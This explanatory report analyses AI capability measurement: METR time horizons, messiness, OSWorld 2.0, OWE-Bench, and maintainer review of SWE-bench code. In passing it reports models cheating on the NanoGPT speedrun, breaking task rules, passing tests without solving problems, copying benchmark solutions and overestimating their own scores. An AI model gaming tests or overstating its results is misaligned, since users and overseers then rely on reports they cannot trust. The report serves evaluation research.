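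The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. For the new set, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while that of GPT-5 rose from 2 h 18 min to 3 h 34 min, although neither model had changed. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better but admits that it measures a slightly different trend.

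METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which had a smaller effect. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6 minutes with the new software, but the horizons of most other models METR compared changed less.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find the point at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, it had few of the harder kind left. Opus 4.6 solved some of the most difficult tasks, which is why its confidence interval reached 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

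In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. *The Customer Is the Builder* therefore excludes all models above that limit from its trend calculations.

The formula shows why the scale stops working at this point. With a β of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 65% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 77%. TH1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If they all took exactly eight hours, the first model would complete 20 of them and the second 24, so four more successes would double the horizon. In addition, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks.

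A judgement about scoring can then affect the estimate more than anything else. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had broken the rules of a task. These values are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the TH1.1 release. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it is hard to see what anyone could conclude from them except that the model was near or above the ceiling.

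The remedy was longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gave METR's next results, with a new suite called TH2. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

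That is a doubling time of about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days the TH1.1 release gives for the period since 2024 and almost the same as the 109 days from the older task set. The new results therefore look like a continuation of recent growth rather than a further acceleration. Faisal says METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which makes the difference look small, but the 2025 paper reported a doubling every seven months.

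Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates, so the figure of a working week may be inexact. Longer tasks help METR distinguish between strong models, but they don't make the estimates of human time more exact. The suite also includes tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse.

### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Going from 3 to 30 minutes should then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the time by ten. The two increases have the same height on METR's chart because its axis is logarithmic.

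Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others but never fall. All models share the same curve, so it describes the tasks rather than any one model. In a more elaborate version, they also infer each task's own difficulty from which models solved it. Two tasks of the same length can then differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family can be similar.

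They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time up to about 2 minutes, hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, and then steadily again. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a modest improvement to do 30-minute tasks, but a much larger one to then do 5-hour tasks.

The reason the middle is so flat is uncertain. Part of it may be that people spend much of a short task reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer. If so, the measured times exaggerate the differences between these tasks. Kwa and colleagues had noticed a related irregularity, a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute, which come from different collections.

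A more flexible curve will always fit existing data better, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested how well their method predicts results that were not used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their method scored better than METR-style straight lines on all twelve measures of accuracy. The advantage is clearer for all the models together than for most individual models.

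The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide, so the flat stretch is no reason to doubt the horizon of Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the correction changes how to interpret that growth, because part of it during 2023 and 2024 crossed a range in which tasks that took humans longer were not much harder.

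Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their revised horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of which models are more capable, and by how much, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

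Nguyen and Fithian argue that there is no particular reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond the 30 hours that TH1.1 covers. A week-long task that consists of five similar one-day jobs might be hardly more difficult for an agent than one of those jobs, while a week-long task in which every decision depends on the previous one might be much more difficult. If TH2 contains many tasks made up of similar shorter jobs, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the horizon.

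Forecasts depend heavily on that assumption. Kwa and colleagues expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from a horizon of one 40-hour week to one month takes about two doublings, which would take about seven months at the rate Faisal reports and more than fourteen at the original rate. Both calculations assume that the step from a week to a month is no harder than any other fourfold increase.

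### Marcus and the 50% bar

When METR published the Mythos result in May, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that this was true only because METR sets a low bar, requiring a model to succeed just half the time. In his view, unreliability is the central problem with generative AI, and models still have plenty of room to improve if they must succeed on 80% or 95% of attempts at the same tasks. He adds that the graph covers only software and that processes that double for a while rarely keep doubling.

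The low bar matters less when the person checking the work can spot failures. A programmer who reads and tests every change can throw away the bad half and still save time, but an office manager who cannot recognise a faulty export does not know what to throw away.

METR's 80% horizons address part of the objection, because models have also improved at this higher standard. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. But the 80% horizons are much shorter. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours on METR's chart, against at least 16 hours at 50%, and company records suggest much shorter horizons for everyday work. Four hours is well within the range of TH1.1, so Marcus is right that the tasks had not become useless.

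The matching trends are weaker evidence than they appear, though. If all models have the same β, every 80% horizon is the same fraction of the corresponding 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate. METR's standard method lets β vary between models, but a version with a common β predicted unseen results better on eleven of Nguyen and Fithian's twelve measures. The second chart may therefore add little information to the first.

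Individual 80% horizons can also be erratic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's older task set but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Its 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found ratios of four to six. Opus 4.5 may have been unusually uneven, or the data may have been too thin to estimate how steeply its success rate fell with task length. With a β of 0.6, its 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes.

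There are no dependable figures for horizons at a 95% success rate. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot confidently measure horizons at very high success rates with so few tasks. The 8 minutes in the worked example come from a curve that depends mostly on other tasks, and a few mistakes in the tests could ruin the estimate. If one short task in twenty has a faulty scoring program that rejects every solution, even a perfect agent cannot exceed 95% on short tasks. METR would need many more tasks, with very few errors in them, to measure the reliability that Marcus has in mind.

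### Comparing money instead of time

All of these horizons reduce a run to a pass or a fail and ignore its cost. The expenditure horizon avoids both problems. It is the budget up to which an agent is better value than people, and METR calculates it from tasks whose results can always be improved.

For example, suppose an agent makes a program 1% faster for $500 and then finds no further improvements, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. With $1,000 to spend, the agent is the better choice, because people would achieve only 0.4%. People match the agent at $2,500 and do better with any larger budget, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500.

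METR first tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest whose participants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, according to The Decoder. METR gave each model the contest's 78th record, from March 2026, and up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Based on METR's estimate of human costs, these gains are worth roughly $2,500 and $3,750, respectively.

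By comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but he considered most of them just changes to settings. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. Several attempts involved cheating, such as switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

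The starting point may have made the models look worse than they are. People had already found 78 improvements, presumably including the easiest, so the next 1% gain may cost a person more than METR estimates. If so, the agents' gains were worth more than METR credits them with. The dollar figures also depend on wages and the price of computing, which can change even when the model doesn't.

An expenditure horizon has no ceiling like the one TH1.1 reached, since a program can nearly always be made a little faster. METR has kept using the contest for this purpose. A low-budget version was one of five tasks in its September evaluation of whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). But the speedrun is still a puzzle-like task, with a stated goal and results judged by time, and the models worked on it alone. METR suggests that people who use agents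 for the right parts of the work could do better than people or agents working alone, and that testing this would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

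## Whether results carry over from clean tasks to messier ones

METR measures time horizons on tasks that have clear goals and that agents work on alone. To see how far these results apply elsewhere, researchers compare models' scores on other kinds of tasks. In 2026, the best scores ranged from almost 100% on a set of abstract games to about 20% on long office workflows.

### Games without instructions

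In March 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games played on a coloured grid. An agent sees the grid, chooses one of a few actions and sees what changes. Nobody tells it what the actions do or what completes a level, so it has to find out by experimenting. The games require almost no knowledge of language or the world, so they are very different from office work.

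The human testers also got no instructions. As a group they solved every game, though individual testers may not have. ARC Prize uses their results as the standard for efficiency. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the agent needed, and squares the result. If a person needed 50 actions, an agent that takes 100 gets 25% for the level, and one that never finishes gets zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

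Quite different performances can therefore get the same score. If all levels counted equally, an agent could score 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on 63% of the levels and failing the rest.

The best score at the release was 0.5%, and by July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features. These features determine what remains in the model's context from earlier in a long run. A game can last hundreds of moves, and an agent that no longer has a record of what a switch did two levels ago has to use extra moves to find out again. Each wasted move lowers its score.

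ARC Prize uses the 62.7% figure to compare Astra with other models. Someone who wants to know how well Astra can play these games inside OpenAI's own software might prefer the 99.9% figure.

Harnesses also affect results on everyday tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a benchmark of personal errands that involve emails, calendars, receipts and chats. Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The choice of model usually mattered more than the harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models.

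A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that an agent can explore an unfamiliar system, work out its rules and remember them. Those abilities would help with the office manager's broken export, where the agent also has to discover the goal. But a game's goal is already in its code, and the agent knows immediately when it has reached it. The accountants' import gives no such signal, so the agent could produce a file that looks right and not learn about the missing tax lines unless it asked.

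### Measuring messiness

Even in METR's collection, agents reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail at others of the same length. One possible reason is messiness, METR's word for features of real work that clean test tasks lack.

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task messier and checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for each one, adding one point per feature. For instance, a task is messier if the situation changes while the agent works, if resources are limited, or if a mistake may be impossible to undo. It is also messier if the instructions don't explain how METR will score the result, if the agent has to look for information it wasn't given, or if the agent must coordinate with others in real time.

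The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

To separate messiness from length, the researchers compared the models' success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length alone. Each additional point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. Three extra points would therefore reduce an agent's chance of success from 50% to about 26%. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles (β = 0.6), making a task 3.4 times as long would have the same effect. An agent with a four-hour horizon on ordinary tasks would then have a horizon of about 70 minutes on the messier ones.

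By the same arithmetic, models can perform worse on messy tasks yet improve at a similar rate. If three points of messiness divide every model's horizon by 3.4, the horizon on messy tasks doubles just as often as the horizon on clean ones but lags by about 1.8 doublings, which is a year at one doubling every 207 days.

Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and found that success rates had risen at about the same pace in both. Witkin objects that no model at the time had exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half. A model can improve quickly and still fail most of the time, but trends are harder to compare when success rates are that low.

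A bigger limitation is the choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues name five systematic differences between their tasks and real work:

1. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for value judgements.
2. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
3. Few tasks require the agent to make good use of a scarce resource.
4. Few tasks punish a single mistake.
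5. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

Witkin gives them credit for being open about this, but he considers the tasks too contrived to show much about real jobs. The differences also limit the messiness analysis. A program scores all the tasks, so even the messiest half is work that a program can check. The analysis shows that agents improved at checkable tasks with some messy features, but not whether they improved as fast at tasks that only a person can judge.

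METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from existing benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming contests and computer use (operating ordinary programs through the screen). Horizons in computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but had grown at a similar rate. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take about three to four years at one doubling every 207 days, or about 1.6 to 2 years at one every 110 days. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

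### An expense claim with interruptions

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, presents a newer test of computer use. Tasks in the original OSWorld take people a median of about two minutes. The 108 workflows in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and three quarters of them involve two or more applications or services.

In one workflow, the agent has to claim back an expense through an outdated company portal. It follows a PDF tutorial, finds the right amount in a pile of receipts, and traces the order through an email account and a bank account. It needs employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user. A program plays the user, using a fixed set of facts.

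A scoring program then checks the final state of the computer against a list of conditions, 27 per task on average. A language model judges the few things that ordinary code cannot, such as whether an email suits the situation. Those judgements account for 11.5% of the total score.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, meeting every condition on 20.6% of the workflows, with an average partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed about 13% but used less than a fifth as many tokens. Both models had successors within months. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of the original OSWorld, so the new workflows look like a hard test of whether success on clean tasks carries over to messy ones.

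But the new workflows are also 48 times as long. With METR's formula and a β of 0.6, an agent that completes 83.5% of two-minute tasks should complete about 15% of tasks that take 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than that. This calculation is rough, since β comes from software tasks and the workflows vary in length, but it means the drop in score is not by itself evidence that messiness hurt performance.

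Comparing tasks by how hard people find them is more informative. Agents struggled with 76.3% of the workflows that were hard for people, but also with 44.4% of those that were easy. Human difficulty therefore helps predict what agents will find difficult, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular easy job. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that the trends in software time horizons transfer only partly to computer use.

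The agents rarely had trouble with clicking, typing or writing code. They forgot constraints from the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. They did worst when a task required them to reconstruct information that was not visible on the screen, such as the current status of several related claims.

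Agents made similar mistakes on ShellBench. In one task, they failed in 79.5% of cases to allow for picking up a child from school, according to UA.News. A parent is unlikely to consider this the difficult part of planning a day. Even when the result was broadly correct, the agents broke at least one safety requirement in about 10% of attempts.

OSWorld 2.0's tasks are still cleaner than real office work. A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of them, learning about unfamiliar jobs from tutorials, documentation and online discussions. XLANG Lab also tried questionnaires in which people described their own work, but respondents rarely helped fill in missing context afterwards. Because the workflows have to be scorable, the annotators revised or removed any whose requirements remained ambiguous, and the simulated user's answers to an agent's necessary questions are set in advance.

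### Engineering for conditions the agent cannot see

OSWorld 2.0 uses a fixed list of conditions to define a finished task, but real engineers often have to decide when something is finished and under which conditions it has to work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this on 26 engineering tasks. The researchers work at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI projects, and had specialists write the tasks, which include speeding up a database, training a small language model on chess tactics and locating a series of earthquakes.

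The agent gets a working first version, documentation and some example cases, and has 4 to 18 hours. A separate program scores the result on hidden cases that an engineer would expect from the task description. The starting version counts as 0% and an estimate of the best attainable result as 100%, with no pass mark.

One task is to design an electric aircraft. The agent has a brief, a parts catalogue, the autopilot's code and a small budget for measuring parts. It can make a few practice flights but cannot use the simulator that will grade the design. It has to build its own models of the physics and decide which conditions to prepare for. The simulator then flies the aircraft 34 times, across three missions in varying wind. Of 112 attempts by 14 models, only one reached the 100% mark.

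For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues could apply the same scoring rule to the example cases and the hidden ones. Every model scored lower on the hidden cases, by an average of 18 points, a difference they call the deployment gap. The export function had a small version of this gap, since it passed its twelve tests but the file failed on computers with German settings.

The agents also didn't know how large the gap was. When Cole and colleagues asked them to predict their hidden scores, they guessed 21 points too high on average. This matters for autonomy because users often have only the agent's own report to judge the work by. If they accept it, the faults will show up only when the product is in use.

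The example cases were still useful for choosing between solutions. For the strongest models, picking the attempt with the best hidden score out of eight would add 14 to 18 points. Picking by the agent's own results on the example cases would keep about half of that gain. An agent's tests can thus help it find a better design even when they lead it to greatly overestimate how good that design is.

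Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest overall score, 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. These scores are a poor guide to engineering ability in general, because Cole and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for current agents. They rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged two thirds or more of the maximum score, and kept 26 of the roughly 400 that had passed automated checks. They used GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 for this selection, so the tasks may be especially hard for those four. Fable 5.2 was not among them, which may explain some of its lead and its improvement over Fable 5.1, which scored 29.1%.

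The selection is less of a problem for the deployment gap, which compares an agent with itself. But the 18-point gap doesn't measure how much worse agents are than engineers, because engineers also build things that work on the test bench and fail outside it. A fair comparison would require measuring engineers' gap on the same tasks.

### Tasks that METR's staff had to judge

OWE-Bench hides cases from the agent, but a program still scores the results. In November 2026, METR published new time horizons along with results on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks.

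In one study, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is close to an open-ended product task because the people who would use the product judge it, many different designs could be good, and nobody can list in advance everything that makes an evaluation worth running.

The other task was to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. With ratings to compare against, evaluators can score a model's judgement without having an expert read every answer. But the score measures agreement with the raters, and on philosophical questions a model could disagree with a rater and be right.

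Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements conflict if the bar means usefulness, but both can be true if the bar is lower, for instance if a design passes when it is sensible but METR would not bother to run it. Both imply that the best designs were at most marginal, and the comparison with the previous year suggests that models are getting better at this work too.

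Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped develop the argument that benchmarks favour tasks precise enough to train on, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said understanding the problem fully would take much more work.

### A constant lag or a growing gap

Agents may do worse on messy work by a constant factor, as in the messiness analysis, in which case their current scores on clean tasks predict their later results on messy ones. Alternatively, the gap may be growing because developers can train models most easily on tasks that a program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. In coding or mathematics, a program can assign millions of these rewards. METR's staff could not judge millions of evaluation designs,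 and the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear.

The two interpretations soon lead to very different forecasts. Suppose horizons are four times as long on clean tasks as on messy ones. In two years, the ratio will still be four if both horizons double every four months, but it will be about 24 if horizons on messy tasks double only every seven months.

The computer-use results allow a rough check. With a β of 0.6, Opus 4.8's scores imply a horizon of about 13 minutes on the original OSWorld and 20 minutes on OSWorld 2.0. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks, which is 36 to 55 times as long. METR's 2025 comparison gave a factor of 40 to 100. So the gap seems to have stayed about the same size while the horizons grew several times over. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the factor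 could be anywhere from 15 to 300, and the gap could have grown or shrunk considerably.

Naam argues that the gap between benchmark performance and performance on real work is growing. He compares benchmark trends with OpenAI's records of its staff's research tasks, which are closer to real work than any benchmark. In those records, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trends predict. The benchmark side of the comparison is weaker. METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models, so Naam relies on extrapolations, including one from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. If the extrapolated task lengths are too long, some of the widening he sees is forecast error. Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate.

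When METR revised its software tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, even though both the old and new sets consisted of clean tasks. A similar difference in growth between clean and messy tasks, even if carefully measured, could easily have causes other than messiness.

The evidence better supports a constant lag than a growing gap on tasks that a program can check, including fairly messy ones. It doesn't cover work that only people can judge, where the gap should grow if the argument about training is right. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar is progress, but it doesn't give a doubling time to compare with that of software horizons. To make that comparison, researchers would have to give the same judgement tasks to several generations of models and have people with consistent standards score all the results. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers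 behind the November results, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

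## The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

Clean and messy benchmarks usually differ in several ways. OSWorld 2.0's workflows, for example, are messier than the original OSWorld's, but also 48 times as long. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving an agent's finished work to two judges. The task, model, harness and output are then the same, so any difference between the verdicts must come from the judges.

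Open-source software is well suited to this kind of comparison. Anyone who wants to change a project's code submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main version. Many pull requests include tests, so researchers can take an old request, have an agent write its own version of the code, run the tests on it, and ask someone who knows the project's standards to review it.

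### Fifteen pieces of code from 2025

METR made this comparison in August 2025, partly to understand why experienced developers in one of its trials had worked more slowly with AI. It chose 18 tasks from two large projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple harness and could not see the tests. METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

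The code passed all of the original author's tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). This is close to the 44% success rate that METR's time horizons would predict for a 1.3-hour task, given Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour and a β of 0.6.

METR's staff then picked one run per task at random and read the code from 15 of those runs. They checked for five kinds of problem, any of which would prevent a merge. Four of the 15 runs had passed the tests.

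| Problem | Code that failed the tests | Code that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other weaknesses, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

None of the 15 was ready to merge, and each had at least three of the five problems. Apart from errors in the main function, the problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. METR had told the agent to run any formatting checks it found in the project, so a lack of instructions cannot fully explain the formatting errors.

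The text-slicing function with 26 tests was one of the better attempts. It behaved exactly like the human version, but it was longer, included unnecessary checks, and did its own counting instead of calling a function the project already had. It also needed more tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

In another task, the agent had to write a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version returned the list and skipped empty positions, while the human version did neither. None of the six tests checked either difference, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the request which behavior was right.

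The four pieces of code that passed would have taken an estimated 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the average time the maintainers needed for a whole task. The estimate for all 15 was 42 minutes each. These are rough guesses by people who did not work on the projects, but they suggest the agent's work was often a useful draft.

Four attempts that passed the tests are too few to show that such code is never mergeable. Even if maintainers would merge half of it, all four attempts would be rejected one time in 16. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and unusually high standards, and METR's staff judged the code in place of the maintainers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the study is interesting mainly for its method.

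### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. This time the judges were four actual maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. All three projects supply problems to SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

The code came from existing benchmark runs of five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded it to private copies of the projects on GitHub so that the review would resemble the maintainers' normal work. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each submission. They could either accept it or request changes and give a main reason. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, one of the most common problems in the earlier study, because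 nobody had told the agents to write any.

Maintainers reviewed the code that passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted code that failed them as rejected. To check this shortcut, METR had maintainers review 31 failed attempts at 27 problems. They would have accepted a failed attempt on only one of the 27 problems.

The maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below the test scores. Some of that difference might be due to strict or inconsistent reviewers rather than poor code, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

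### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human changes. On average, they rated the changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejections seem to have been over details. A model whose code they accepted 68% of the time would therefore do as well as the people whose code is already in the projects.

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's code for 34% of the problems, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores stay the same, because all the human changes pass the tests.

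The correction reduces the average gap from 34.9 to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers accepted their code on about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives about 34%, which is 24 points below 58%. Maintainers accepted about 39 of every 100 AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68 of every 100 human changes.

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers would reject acceptable AI code as often as they rejected acceptable human code. That may not be quite right, because they might have recognised some of the human changes, which are part of their own projects, and accepted them more readily. In that case 68% is too high and the correction too small, which makes the models look worse than they should.

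The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 reviews. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%, so there is little doubt that it exists.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting code as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to a merge. The results were similar, so small remaining fixes don't fully explain the gap.

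The gap was 18 points at scikit-learn, 23 at Sphinx and 43 at pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is hard to tell whether their results reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests. Some of it was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the project, and some did not solve the reported problem.

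The reasons for failure varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed without solving the problem. Maintainers accepted hardly more code from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, they rejected Opus 4's code only for poor quality. The acceptance rate barely reflects this progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards, though it passed the tests about as often as the best of them.

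These differences matter when choosing a model from a benchmark table, because two models with the same score may write code that needs very different amounts of cleanup.

METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Corrected acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. At scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study therefore does little to settle whether agents' work on judged tasks is falling further behind.

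Each agent had a single attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. So METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write mergeable code, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. For example, a comment such as "use our existing function for this" might be enough to get a rejected change merged.

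But that comment would be an intervention. The study measures how often an agent's first attempt is acceptable as it stands, which is close to how this field defines autonomy. That rate is a much poorer measure of how useful the agent is to a maintainer who has time to reply.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers filter out unfair problems. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it looked for unfair problems that remained. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one.

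They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one request for the code-checking tool Pylint is to add type information to its diagrams, but the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One request for the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the tests cover three because the human author had fixed all three together.

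The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible and the rest were fair, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left hardly any room to measure progress.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the request did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorization, which would not help with a new request.

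OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task and counted 249 broken ones. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

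An independent audit of all the tasks, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found a lower share, with 15% to 24% unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. The two estimates cover slightly different things, since OpenAI also counted overly lenient tests, which its engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

If 30% of the tasks were unsolvable, no agent could score above 70%. The 80.3% score shows that agents pass some of the broken tasks, whether by satisfying lenient tests, guessing what strict tests require or finding the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

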